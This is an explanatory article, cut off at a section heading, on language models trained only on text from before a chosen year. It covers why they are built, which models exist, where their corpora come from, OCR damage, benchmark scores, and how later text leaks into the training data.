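# Language models trained only on historical text, and what they show about past values

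## What is a historical language model, and why would anyone train one?

A historical language model is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, trained only on text written before a chosen year, such as 1875, 1913 or 1930. The text comes from sources such as books, newspapers and court records. The model writes in the style of these sources and tends to reproduce their assumptions about marriage, race, empire and work, which is why it interests historians and psychologists as well as computer scientists.

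Most work on historical language models dates from 2024 or later. The terms "vintage", "time-locked", "historically bounded" and "History LM" all refer to these models. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* takes the lack of a fixed name as one sign that the field is new.

### How a model learns to continue text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers used to calculate the probabilities.

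Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, sets those numbers. The program predicts each token in a very large body of text from the ones before it, then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. This lowers the sum of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ over every position $t$ in the corpus. The sum does not measure whether the text is true or decent. As the AI researcher Owain Evans says in a talk on such models, pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, "not to say true things" (Evans, in *Vintage Large Language Models*).

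A language model's predictions depend heavily on the text it was trained on. One example is the unfinished sentence "A wife who takes a job although her husband earns enough for both is…", reworded from one that *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) adapted from a 1936 opinion poll. In print from 1910, a likely ending might be "neglecting her home" or "taking the place of a man with a family to feed", while in text from 2020 it might be "making her own choice". (These endings are illustrations, not model output.) Two models with identical code, each trained on text from one of these periods, would give different answers because different words followed sentences like this one in their training text.

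A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since printed questions often come in lists. Post-training turns a base model into a conversation partner, usually by training it further on example exchanges and on ratings of its replies. This stage is awkward for historical models because no transcripts of conversations with a machine exist from their period. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one solution, which was to make their first example exchanges from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias.

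The cutoff is the date after which the builders try to keep all text out of training. Some later material gets in anyway, a problem known as temporal leakage. The builders' reasons for choosing a date can be mundane. Levine and colleagues stopped at the end of 1930 because United States copyright has expired on works up to that point. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) uses the last year before the First World War.

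### Old text, fine-tuning and role-play

Two much cheaper methods can also produce Victorian-sounding prose, and people easily confuse them with training a model only on historical text. Fine-tuning takes a finished modern model and continues its training on a small set of old texts. Prompting leaves the model unchanged and puts an instruction before the question, such as "answer as an English clergyman of 1870 would".

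Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tried all three approaches on early twentieth-century prose. They prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to continue passages from books of the period. They fine-tuned the smaller GPT-4o-mini on roughly 200 period passages for $29.50. They also used GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914, at an estimated cost of $1,440.

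One of their test passages, from 1913, breaks off as it turns to the use of "cold light" in instantaneous photography. GPT-4o continued with wildlife, candid shots and the intrusiveness of flash, while GPT-1914 continued with collodion paper, gelatine plates and the danger of letting the temperature fall below 20°C. GPT-1914's passage is less coherent, as the researchers say its output generally is, but it refers to materials from 1913, whereas GPT-4o's fluent paragraph could have come from a present-day camera magazine.

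The three kinds of model differ in where their weights came from. A fine-tuned model writes in a period style but still retains what it learned from modern text in pretraining. Hayk Grigorian, a student who built a model from nineteenth-century London texts, trained it from scratch for this reason. He writes in the project notes for *TimeCapsule LLM* that if he fine-tuned an existing model, the information already in it "won't go away". Prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged. *Chrono-sampling*, for instance, simulates respondents to past American election surveys by giving a modern GPT model a time limit and a backstory.

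Evans describes another hybrid, a model trained on everything up to the present with a date attached to each document, so that a user can ask for text from a given year. He does not count it as truly vintage, because later material could still influence the output.

### Hindsight contamination

The main reason to train a historical model, despite the expense, is to avoid hindsight contamination. A modern model's training text covers how events turned out, and this affects how the model describes the time before anyone knew. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare this to the position of a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the Second World War and the Holocaust. Living witnesses can answer new questions about their youth, but Yakura and colleagues point out that they too have spent decades learning what came next.

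Economists call a version of this problem lookahead bias. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) studies models that forecast the economy from the US central bank's statements. A model given a statement from 2021 may already have learned about the inflation of 2022 during training. If it then predicts rising prices, it may be relying partly on memory of what happened.

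Telling a modern model to forget everything after 1910 doesn't remove that knowledge, because an instruction only adds text to the input and leaves the weights unchanged. The instruction can make the model more likely to produce the sort of thing a modern corpus suggests a person in 1910 would write. That is often enough to keep explicit anachronisms out of the answer, but it is much less reliable at keeping out the influence of later knowledge. If a user tells the model that the year is 1910 and asks when the next great European war will begin, it may well decline to say. But if the user asks which Belgian town would be a safe place to raise a family, the link between Ypres and ruin is still in the weights and can affect the answer without any mention of a war.

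Tests partly support this. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested prompted cutoffs on factual, semantic and counterfactual questions and found both potential and limits. Yakura and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that the hard cases are those where later knowledge bears on a question only through cause and effect, as with the Belgian town. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) added recall steps before the answer and improved results across three models, most of all on those counterfactual questions. Better prompts change what the model writes but don't remove the information it has stored. Removing it would mean altering the weights, and Underwood and colleagues doubt that such "machine forgetting" would be any easier than starting again, since it would have to erase a whole social context rather than a single fact.

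They also found that when they prompted modern models to write as if in 1914, up to 20% of the answers, depending on the model, contained disclaimers of the form "in 1914, it is not yet known that…", which no one in 1914 could have written.

Still, a model can make good predictions without contamination. Arunkumar and colleagues asked models about past economic growth, giving them only a date. Some of these models had trained solely on text from before the outcome, so they could not have read the answer. They scored up to 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, apparently from general expectations about dates and eras. Most modern models did recall which years had been strong, but only a comparison with the date-limited models showed how much of the score came from recall. Historical models can therefore also serve as a control group for modern ones.

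### What the early proposals hoped for

*Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools* (Varnum, Baumard and colleagues, 2024), an opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, brought the idea to behavioural scientists in October 2024. It suggested using such models as stand-ins for people who are no longer available to take part in experiments, and called these simulated participants "faux individuals". In examples quoted by Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, researchers might compare how far Vikings, ancient Romans and early modern Japanese cooperate in economic games, or look at attitudes to gender roles in ancient Persia.

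Michael Varnum, a social psychologist, explained the appeal of historical language models in an interview for Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*. Psychologists who study cultural change have to rely on indirect evidence, such as divorce records, crime figures or the vocabulary of books. But modern language models had begun to reproduce the results of experiments on living people. In one project, language models simulated the participants in 70 large survey experiments, and the results correlated at about 0.9 with those from real respondents. Varnum reasoned that models trained on historical text might be able to simulate people from the past in the same way. He hoped in particular to learn whether findings that hold across today's cultures, such as differences between men and women in preferred sexual strategies, also held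 centuries ago.

The 0.9 figure is meaningful because there were real respondents to compare with, but there are none for Vikings. Varnum acknowledged that surviving writing over-represents the educated and the elite. He suggested reweighting the models' answers using what psychologists know about social class today, but that assumes class affected people's minds then roughly as it does now, which is the sort of claim the simulated participants are meant to test. His other suggestion, to check the output against independent historical records, seems sounder, as does his advice to begin only 100 or 150 years back. He called the idea "kind of speculative". He described his early examples, models that listed the wrong number of planets and presented the four humours as fact, as fine-tuned, so the distinction between fine-tuning and training from scratch was not yet firm.

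By contrast, Evans's talk, from which Levine and colleagues take the word "vintage", is largely about testing AI, and it treats the models of 2024 as the current ones. A cutoff lets examiners test a model on questions whose answers are known today but were not in its training text. Evans suggests training a model on text up to 2019 and seeing how well it forecasts the next five years, including the course of the pandemic once the first reports come in. He also suggests training one on text up to 1989 to see whether it can reinvent the web or quantum computing, and one on text up to 1600 to see whether it gets anywhere near Newton's laws.

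He also had humanistic reasons. The first was "time travel", or learning what it would be like to talk to someone from 1700. A model could also combine Chinese and European texts that no scholar of the time had read together, and so explore an intellectual history that never happened. Or it could measure how surprising special relativity was, by checking how low a probability a model trained on earlier text assigns to it. He expected money and data to be the obstacles, since a state-of-the-art model would need perhaps 50 trillion words and $200 million. He also doubted that any old corpus could be perfectly clean, because of what he calls "a shadow of the future on past data", meaning that what survives depends on what later people cared to keep.

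Levine and colleagues add another reason. Nearly all current models are trained on text from the web or on the output of other models that were, so nobody can say how much of what researchers have learned about language models is true of language in general and how much is specific to the web. Training a model on other text gives researchers a comparison.

Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, of the University of Zurich, want something closer to a research tool for economic historians. They define a true History LLM as one that reflects the "mental worlds" in historical texts only up to a clear cutoff. They hope to extend measures of attitudes and beliefs back to before surveys existed, and to study how people reasoned without knowing what would happen next. They place this in an older tradition, citing R. G. Collingwood, who thought historians should re-enact past thought, and Robert Fogel, the economic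 historian known for asking what would have happened if history had gone differently. They do not expect the models to replace historians.

These hopes place different requirements on a model. A forecasting test needs training data with nothing later than the cutoff date, and the model hardly needs to resemble anyone who ever lived, whereas a simulated Roman is useful only if it resembles Romans. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compare the "collective mentality" that Varnum and his co-authors sought with the Zurich group's more modest goal of "capable research assistants". They caution that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds of the people who wrote them.

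### A time capsule that writes new text

Grigorian named his project after the time capsule, and the comparison is exact in one respect, since the model's weights stay fixed once training stops. Unless somebody trains it further, the model will assign the same probabilities to the same sentence in 2036 as it does today, while any human witness would change in that time.

Comparing a historical language model to a time capsule is misleading in one respect, because a capsule holds documents and a language model mostly does not. The talkie model of Levine and colleagues has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens. That is twenty tokens for every weight, far too many to store word for word, so the model retains something closer to a summary. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* describes prices and election results as "lossy" representations: they usefully condense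 what many people know and want, but nobody can recover the individuals from them. The weights of a historical model are lossy in the same way.

Historical language models reproduce some fragments of their training text word for word, including unwanted ones. An early version of Grigorian's model would print "Digitized by Google", a stamp from the scans. But most output is new. Given the opening "It was the year of our Lord 1834", a later version continued that "the streets of London were filled with protest and petition" and mentioned Lord Palmerston, who was foreign secretary at the time. Within a few lines the passage went off topic, to the men "who first settled in the Gospel at Jerusalem". Grigorian was pleased that the year, the unrest and the minister fit together, but a historian could not cite the passage as a source, because no one in 1834 wrote it.

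The model also learns only from texts that survived. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that these models capture the structure of surviving archives and do not simulate past minds or populations. They therefore provide better evidence of how texts from 1900 discuss divorce than of what people in 1900 thought about it.

This is why we speak of a model's *expressed values*, meaning the moral and social judgements in its output, without claiming that the model holds them as a person would. These values are best thought of as frequencies, because a model asked the same question a hundred times may condemn the working wife in seventy answers and excuse her in the rest. Yakura and colleagues therefore sampled each item repeatedly and favoured the most frequent position. The result still depends on the wording of the question, any post-training, and which books were in the corpus.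 Luo and colleagues describe their model as reflecting "one possible 1913 worldview", and a different set of books from the same year could have produced another.

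## Which models have been built, and from what text?

More than a dozen historical language models exist as of December 2026. Most come from one person or a small group, most are in English, and all are small by current standards. The best-documented ones have cutoffs between 1840 and 1946. Copyright law and the selection of texts that libraries have scanned explain much of this range.

### The models in order of appearance

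The earliest of the well-known models is Hayk Grigorian's TimeCapsuleLLM, from 2025. It was trained on London publications from 1800 to 1875, taken from Project Gutenberg and the Internet Archive, two free online libraries. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) lists versions with 16 million to 1.2 billion weights. Grigorian described the project on Reddit as he worked, and other hobbyists followed. One of them, the programmer Cristi Constantin, found the posts in February 2026 and spent the next three months building his own model from pre-1900 text. In *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, Constantin (2026) reports spending about $80 on rented graphics processors.

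Ranke-4B, from the Zurich group of Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, followed in December 2025. It is named after Leopold von Ranke, the German historian who wanted to show how the past "actually was". It is a family of models with 4 billion weights each and training text cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. A researcher could ask the 1939 and 1946 models the same question to see how seven more years of text, most of them war years, change the answer.

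Several English models came out in the first half of 2026. Trip Venturella's Mr. Chatterbox was trained on British texts from Queen Victoria's reign, and Michael Hla's GPT-1900 on text from before 1900. In April, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie-1930-13b, the largest so far. TypewriterLM, the 1913 model of Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, was out by late May.

The first documented models in other languages appeared in October. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese, the literary language that educated Chinese people used for some two thousand years. The model's cutoff is 1840, the conventional start of modern Chinese history. Kocur's Wieszcz-XIX covers Polish from 1800 to 1918.

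The table below gives the makers' published figures where they exist. The sizes of Mr. Chatterbox and GPT-1900 come from a comparison by Luo and colleagues.

| Model | Maker | Date | Weights | Training text | Period covered | Release status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM (v2) | Hayk Grigorian | 2025 onward | 1.2 billion | 90 GB of text | 1800–1875, London | Weights public |
| Ranke-4B | Göttlich and colleagues | December 2025 | 4 billion each | 80 billion tokens | Up to 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | No public weights known |
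| Mr. Chatterbox | Trip Venturella | Early 2026 | 340 million | – | 1837–1899, Britain | Weights public |
| GPT-1900 | Michael Hla | Early 2026 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens, going by the file name | Up to 1900 | Weights public |
| talkie-1930-13b | Levine and colleagues | April 2026 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | Up to the end of 1930 | Weights public, corpus not |
| TypewriterLM | Luo and colleagues | By May 2026 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1700–1913 | Weights and data public |
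| Lüshi-1840 | Alex Liu | October 2026 | 983 million | 1.24 billion tokens | Up to 1840, Classical Chinese | Release promised |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Szymon Kocur | October 2026 | 47, 107 and 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens | 1800–1918, Polish | Weights, corpus and code public |

The small models took little money or computing to train. Kocur trained his three for about $104 in total, and Liu's main training run took 21 hours on a single high-end chip. The two largest models needed institutional help. Levine and colleagues thank the grant-maker Coefficient Giving and the AI company Anthropic for money and computing, while Luo and colleagues used Isambard-AI, a British national research facility.

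Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger talkie in the summer of 2026, but there is no public sign of it as of early December. They were aiming for the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and Res Obscura wrote in April that training had already started. In mid-September their project page still said they hoped to release it "this summer", and a paper by Yakura and colleagues from the same month still calls the 13-billion-weight talkie one of the largest models of its kind.

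Ranke-4B also seems to be unavailable to outsiders. According to a summary on daily.dev, the Zurich group intends to publish its training data, code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), with some form of controlled access for sensitive content. But in May 2026 the group's history-llms page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face had no public collections. Luo and colleagues describe Ranke-4B but did not test it, and all the historical models they did test can be downloaded. So for now, other researchers can't check what the Zurich group reports about its models.

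*BodleianLLM*, a project at Oxford's Bodleian Libraries, is still at an early stage, and its web page lists the postdoctoral researcher as "to be appointed". The project runs from September 2026 to August 2027 and is funded by the university's John Fell Fund. The team plans to assemble a documented corpus from Oxford's digitised collections, write tests for humanities tasks such as transcribing manuscripts, train a model on the university's own computers and publish everything. The web page gives no cutoff year, so the result may not be a historical language model in the strict sense.

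Some related models also stop at a fixed date, but mostly to keep lookahead bias out of forecasts and economic measurements. StoriesLM (2024) is a family of small models trained on American newspapers, with cutoffs between 1900 and 1963. They are encoders, which turn text into numbers for analysis and do not write replies. In finance, ChronoGPT and similar families provide one model for each year from about 2000 to 2024. These are easier to build because recent news is digital from the start and carries its publication date.

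### Where the text comes from

A historical model needs text that somebody has already scanned, converted into characters, dated and made available in bulk. Much of the English text comes from Institutional Books, a collection of about 242 billion tokens from volumes in Harvard's libraries.

TypewriterLM is the best case to look at because Luo and colleagues published the exact makeup of its corpus. Institutional Books accounts for 97.7% of it, and books scanned by the British Library for another 1.7%. The remaining 0.6% consists of debates of the British Parliament, papers of the Royal Society, trials at the Old Bailey (London's central criminal court), literary texts, some dialogues and tracts, and five pamphlets from the American Revolution. Luo and colleagues added these texts for variety of style but did not test whether such small amounts make any difference.

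The corpus nominally runs from 1700 to 1913, but most of the tokens come from the nineteenth century, so a typical page is some decades older than the cutoff. The model's answers are therefore an imperfect guide to the opinions of 1913, because many of the books behind them would have been old-fashioned by then.

Talkie draws on a wider range of text: books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law (the published decisions of courts). Its makers credit the Internet Archive, the Institutional Data Initiative (which produced Institutional Books) and Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text. They have not said how much each kind of text contributes. Levine and colleagues released the historical models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can run them freely. The talkie page on Hugging Face offered three sets of weights but no datasets in May 2026,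 so outsiders can't look up whether a given opinion in talkie's output comes from novels, newspapers or judges.

Access also shapes a corpus in ways that have little to do with history. When Kocur collected his Polish text in the summer of 2026, the server of the Polish National Library, which holds the best press of the period, refused requests for its machine-readable text. By November it was letting anyone download the public-domain part without a login, but by then he had fixed his corpus. HathiTrust, a large American library partnership, requires a signed agreement for bulk access, so he left that out as well. What remained was 294,369 documents, mostly newspaper and magazine issues that other libraries had put on the Internet Archive, plus a much smaller set of literary works. (Whose writing the archives preserve in the first place is a separate problem.)

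The Chinese case differs because volunteers and scholars have already transcribed a large body of old texts. However, the files in the open collections lack dates, giving only a title and at best a dynasty, and many are twentieth-century editions with modern notes mixed into the old text. Liu first dated each book by the earliest dynasty name in its opening lines. This method placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, under the Liang dynasty of 502–557. The resulting corpus contained hardly any text from after 1644 except for modern material included by mistake.

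For the second attempt, Liu had a present-day language model use the title, catalogue position and first 160 characters of 9,643 books to judge whether each was composed before 1840. Liu accepted the other 5,291 books, religious texts from established Buddhist and Daoist canons, without this check. After further cleaning and removing duplicates, Liu kept 12,262 of the 14,934 candidate books, totalling 1.28 billion characters. None of the present-day model's writing entered the corpus.

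Hobbyists working in English have a milder version of the same problem. Constantin threw out every document he couldn't date, even good ones. He felt certain of the publication years of only 5,300 books in Project Gutenberg.

### Why so many models stop near 1930, and why text is scarce

In the United States, copyright on older published works lasts 95 years, so books from 1930 became free to use on 1 January 2026, and another year's books follow each January. The supply of print generally grows with each decade up to this cutoff, then drops sharply for anyone avoiding copyrighted text. Underwood and colleagues say this combination of growing publication and copyright law is why the text available for training peaks in the century before 1931, especially in English. A later cutoff is technically possible, and the last of the Ranke-4B models goes up to 1946.

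Models with much earlier cutoffs have far less text to train on. wal.sh's *presci-6L256d* describes a model whose training text stops at 1543, the year Copernicus published his book on the motion of the planets. Its maker trained it on 306 English texts. It has 17.7 million weights, less than one five-hundredth as many as talkie.

Many builders match the number of weights to the amount of text, following a rule of thumb that, for a fixed amount of computing, a model learns best with about twenty tokens per weight. With fewer tokens, a large model is under-trained. The hand-annotated corpus of Polish from 1830 to 1918 holds about a million words, which Kocur calculates is enough for a model of a hundred thousand weights, far too small to write a coherent paragraph.

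TypewriterLM shows what happens at the upper end. With 7.24 billion weights, it should have about

$$7.24 \text{ billion} \times 20 \approx 145 \text{ billion tokens}.$$

Luo and colleagues had 54 billion tokens, enough for a model of about 2.7 billion weights. They built a larger model anyway and trained it on the whole corpus 2.59 times, for a total of roughly 140 billion tokens. Repeating text is a common way to make up for a shortage, but a model learns less from a repeated passage than from a new one. In Kocur's experiments, a second pass over the Polish corpus helped, but making the model bigger helped about twice as much.

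The TypewriterLM corpus is roughly a thousandth of the 50 trillion words that Evans had in mind for a state-of-the-art model. Levine and colleagues think they can push their own collection well past a trillion tokens, which by the same rule would support a model of 50 billion weights or more. They expect such a model to be about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, which would be a large step for historical models but still years behind the best modern ones. After that, further gains would have to come from other languages, unscanned archives and better transcriptions of what has already been scanned.

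### What bad scans cost

All the text in these corpora started on paper, and most of it was digitized with optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns an image of a page into text. Older OCR programs work well on clean, simple pages but badly on narrow newspaper columns, stained paper or decorative type. Levine and colleagues print a sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in which the Emerald City appears as "the Emerald Cit4" and whole lines are turned into punctuation.

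They measured the damage by training models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts and averaging the results over 63 tests. With the same amount of computing, the models trained on conventional OCR reached 30% of the learning efficiency of those trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning, which fixes typical patterns of error, raised this to about 70%. Their report does not give the formula for "learning efficiency", so the percentages are hard to convert into tokens or dollars. Still, the large gain from simple cleaning suggests that a builder short of text may do better to repair the scans than to look for more of them.

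Constantin ran into the same effect by accident. He trained an early toy model on the files in alphabetical order, which put the clean books first. When training reached a dataset full of broken words and stray symbols, the model's predictions gradually got worse.

Newer OCR systems that combine image recognition with a language model make fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that they insert modern facts into old pages. Where the print is unclear, these systems fill in likely wording based on modern text. The invented sentences are harder to filter out than the gibberish from ordinary OCR errors because they read well, and they put later knowledge into the corpus. Levine and colleagues are therefore building their own OCR system for historical text.

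Most builders discard the worst material. Luo and colleagues kept only the Harvard books that scored above 92 for OCR quality, rejoined words that the scanner had split, and dropped any leftover paragraph of fewer than 100 characters. Kocur measured the side effects of such filtering. His pipeline deletes long lines in which fewer than 55% of the words are purely alphabetic. This removed about a tenth of all lines, but those lines held 52% of all the digits. The filter therefore removed price lists, tables and dated entries at a much higher rate than prose, which leaves a model less text from which to learn about prices.

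Even after cleaning, the text can be poor. Kocur had a sample corrected by hand and found that only 0.68% of characters were wrong where the text was legible, but 45% of the passages were too damaged to correct.

### How capable the models are

Comparing a historical model with a commercial chatbot reveals little, because they differ in size, computing and method as well as training text. Levine and colleagues therefore built a "modern twin" of talkie, using the same architecture and amount of computing, but trained it on FineWeb, a filtered collection of present-day web pages.

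The twin does better on average, partly because many standard tests include questions about things nobody knew in 1930. Removing those questions roughly halves the gap. The two models perform about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor OCR and a different mix of subjects explain much of the remaining gap, which is plausible but untested. Because FineWeb differs from talkie's corpus in transcription quality and genre as well as date, a difference between the two models may not reflect a difference between 1930 and today.

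Talkie does better than the twin on questions about the period itself. Underwood and colleagues tested both base models on material from 1831 to 1930, checking whether each gave the highest probability to an authentic answer rather than a false or anachronistic one. Talkie chose correctly on 39.5% of the fill-in-the-gap questions and the twin on 18.2%. On questions of knowledge and inference, talkie scored 44.0% and the twin 34.1%.

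Luo and colleagues made the broadest comparison of the historical models, using two standard multiple-choice tests. ARC has an easy and a hard set of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. They also included two modern models for reference: GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model from 2025.

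| Base model | Weights | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag | HellaSwag in older prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM (v2) | 1.22 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% | 25.9% | – |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 340 million | 33.9% | 22.9% | 28.2% | – |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% | 52.3% |
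| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% | 54.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM scores at or near chance on HellaSwag and the hard ARC science questions. On HellaSwag, Talkie, with 13 billion weights, only matches a web-trained model from 2019 that is an eighth its size. TypewriterLM ties GPT-2 XL on the hard ARC questions, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign of real reasoning ability, but this is weak evidence because both models score only about three points above chance.

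The last column shows how much a test's wording affects scores. Luo and colleagues first removed the HellaSwag items that depend on modern knowledge, which left 5,362 scenes about things like cooking, fishing and family life. This hardly changed the scores. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrite 2,048 of these scenes as if they took place before 1800, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM gained about four points each, talkie scored roughly the same, and the two modern models lost seven and twelve points. TypewriterLM's deficit against Qwen3-4B shrank from 30 points to 14. So part of the historical models' apparent lack of ability is unfamiliarity with modern phrasing. However, the rewritten scenes are a modern model's imitation of old prose, and authentic passages might give different results.

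Levine and colleagues also tested talkie and its smaller relatives on short programming exercises in Python, a language that did not exist in 1930. They gave the models a few example programs and 100 attempts at each exercise. The models did far worse than those trained on the web, though their scores improved a little with size. All of their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the most interesting one, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it produced the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

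The models are weakest at factual recall. Luo and colleagues asked them about historical events from before their cutoffs and accepted an answer only if it gave the right year and some correct detail not in the question. The chat version of talkie met this standard for 34.5% of the events, but its base model did so for only 2.9%, so post-training makes a large difference. TypewriterLM's better chat version scored 6.2% and GPT-1900 5.6%, while Mr. Chatterbox answered one question correctly and TimeCapsuleLLM none. The test included only events that a modern model could identify, so it favours what people still remember today over what seemed important at the time. Even allowing for that, a historian who asks one of the smaller models for a date will usually get a wrong one.

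## How are later knowledge and later values kept out?

Poor recall also makes it hard to tell whether a model was trained on any text from after its cutoff, because a model that retains little of its training text will also retain little of any stray modern pages.

Later material can enter through the pretraining corpus, which may contain text from after the cutoff, and through post-training, which usually involves a present-day language model that introduces its own wording and preferences. Builders have reasonable filters for the corpus, but the talkie, TypewriterLM and Lüshi-1840 teams all report that some later text got through. Post-training is probably the bigger problem for studying values.

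### How later text gets into an old corpus

The simplest way for later text to get into the training data is through a wrong date. If a catalogue lists a book from 1955 under 1905, a filter that uses only catalogue dates will keep it. Levine and colleagues mention this problem, as well as old documents with newer additions, such as an editor's introduction or footnotes. For example, an eighteenth-century planter's diary might have a 1960s preface that condemns his views on slavery. If the catalogue gives only the diary's date, the model learns from the planter's opinions and the editor's as if both came from the same period.

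Libraries and scanning projects also add text. Luo and colleagues removed ownership stamps such as "Harvard College Library", mottoes, catalogue numbers, donors' notes, web addresses and fragments of HTML code. They also cut prices and publishers' addresses from title pages, and the credits to editors and shorthand writers in the Old Bailey trials. Most of this text would give a model little knowledge of the twentieth century, but a model can reproduce it, as Grigorian's did with "Digitized by Google". Luo and colleagues also built their own tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because an existing one would have had a vocabulary drawn from modern text.

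Of the ways later text got in, the dating of serials did the most visible damage to TypewriterLM. The Harvard collection gives each item one primary date. For an ordinary book this is the year of printing, but for a journal or series it may be the year the series began. A filter set to 1913 can therefore admit a volume from the 1970s if the first volume came out early enough.

Luo and colleagues found this out by asking an early version of the model about an event described as "Civil Rights Act abolishes segregation in the USA". The model dated the act to 1964 and wrote that it had "expanded freedom of choice by eliminating barriers to access" to social services and schools. The likely source is a passage on Martin Luther King and the laws that followed the civil rights movement, in a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, a series that began in 1789. The second version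 of the model does not reproduce the answer exactly.

The question gave the law's name and effect, but the model could not have learned the year from anything printed by 1913. The answer also approves of the law in the vocabulary of late twentieth-century American politics, so a moral judgement seems to have leaked in along with the date.

A second answer, that Czechoslovakia became a republic in November 1918, probably came from *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a serial that started in 1882. Luo and colleagues have not found the source of a third answer, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919, so misdated serials may not be the only way that later knowledge gets in.

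For the undated Classical Chinese files, Liu based the cutoff on when a text was composed, so the corpus could include a modern editor's notes on an old text. One medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor after cleaning. Liu also mentions a hobbyist who meant to end a corpus at 1424 but later found eighteenth-century editorial material in 19% of its documents.

### What the filters catch and miss

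Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's corpus with an anachronism classifier based on n-grams. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, so "atomic bomb" is a 2-gram and "Second World War" is a 3-gram. Phrases like these almost never occur in genuine pre-1931 text. Such a classifier scores each document by its phrases, and the builder drops documents that look too modern.

Talkie's classifier classifies whole documents, so a long old book with a short modern preface may pass, because the preface adds only a few telltale phrases. It uses n-grams, which are much better at detecting references to later things than at detecting later opinions. An essay on marriage or religion may therefore pass, whatever decade its attitudes come from, if it mentions nothing datable.

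The filter also missed some later material. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and which important laws he had signed, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed the National Recovery Act, the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act. It is unclear which version of talkie gave this answer, because Levine and colleagues credit it to the 13-billion-weight model in a caption but to an earlier 7-billion-weight version in the main text. They also report that the larger model has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, so later text evidently reached it too.

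Roosevelt's name alone would be weak evidence that talkie had seen later text, because he was governor of New York in 1930 and a model could have guessed that he would rise to higher office. The names of the laws are stronger evidence, since no model could have guessed them. The answer dates two of the laws to 1935, though Congress passed both in 1933. These errors would fit a model that had seen only scattered mentions of the New Deal, but talkie also gets many dates from before its cutoff wrong.

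The Zurich group takes a more cautious approach to dates for Ranke-4B. Göttlich and colleagues drop a document if its source gives an uncertain publication date, and where several dates are possible they use the latest. During training they check that the model is learning facts from before the cutoff and not from after it. Using the latest date excludes some text from before the cutoff, which seems an acceptable loss. It does not help when a catalogue gives a single wrong date without marking it as uncertain, as can happen with serials.

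Users also need to check which version of a model they have. The standard base model in Michael Hla's GPT-1900 family includes some data from after 1900, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes one model in the family. Hla has trained a separate base model on pre-1900 text only. The scores in Luo and colleagues' comparisons are from their tests of the standard model.

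Liu's check on a filter is the most informative so far. The cleaning rules for Lüshi-1840 deleted any paragraph that contained the name of an emperor's reign from 1851 onward, a publisher's name, a year in the Western calendar or the name of a modern scholar. The reign name Guangxu (1875–1908) occurred 2,633 times in Liu's failed first corpus and never in the cleaned one. But as Liu points out, this confirms only that the rules ran, because they delete every paragraph containing that name.

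Checking a corpus with the same rules that cleaned it will always find nothing, so Liu searched for signs of later text that the rules did not use. Liu found fourteen dates from the 1840s, which had survived because the rules began with the following reign, as well as closing notes by editors from 1914 and 1921 and at least four whole books that appear to be later than 1840. Those four books make up only 0.05% of the corpus, but Liu has no total for the rest of the late material.

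### Measuring surprise at later events

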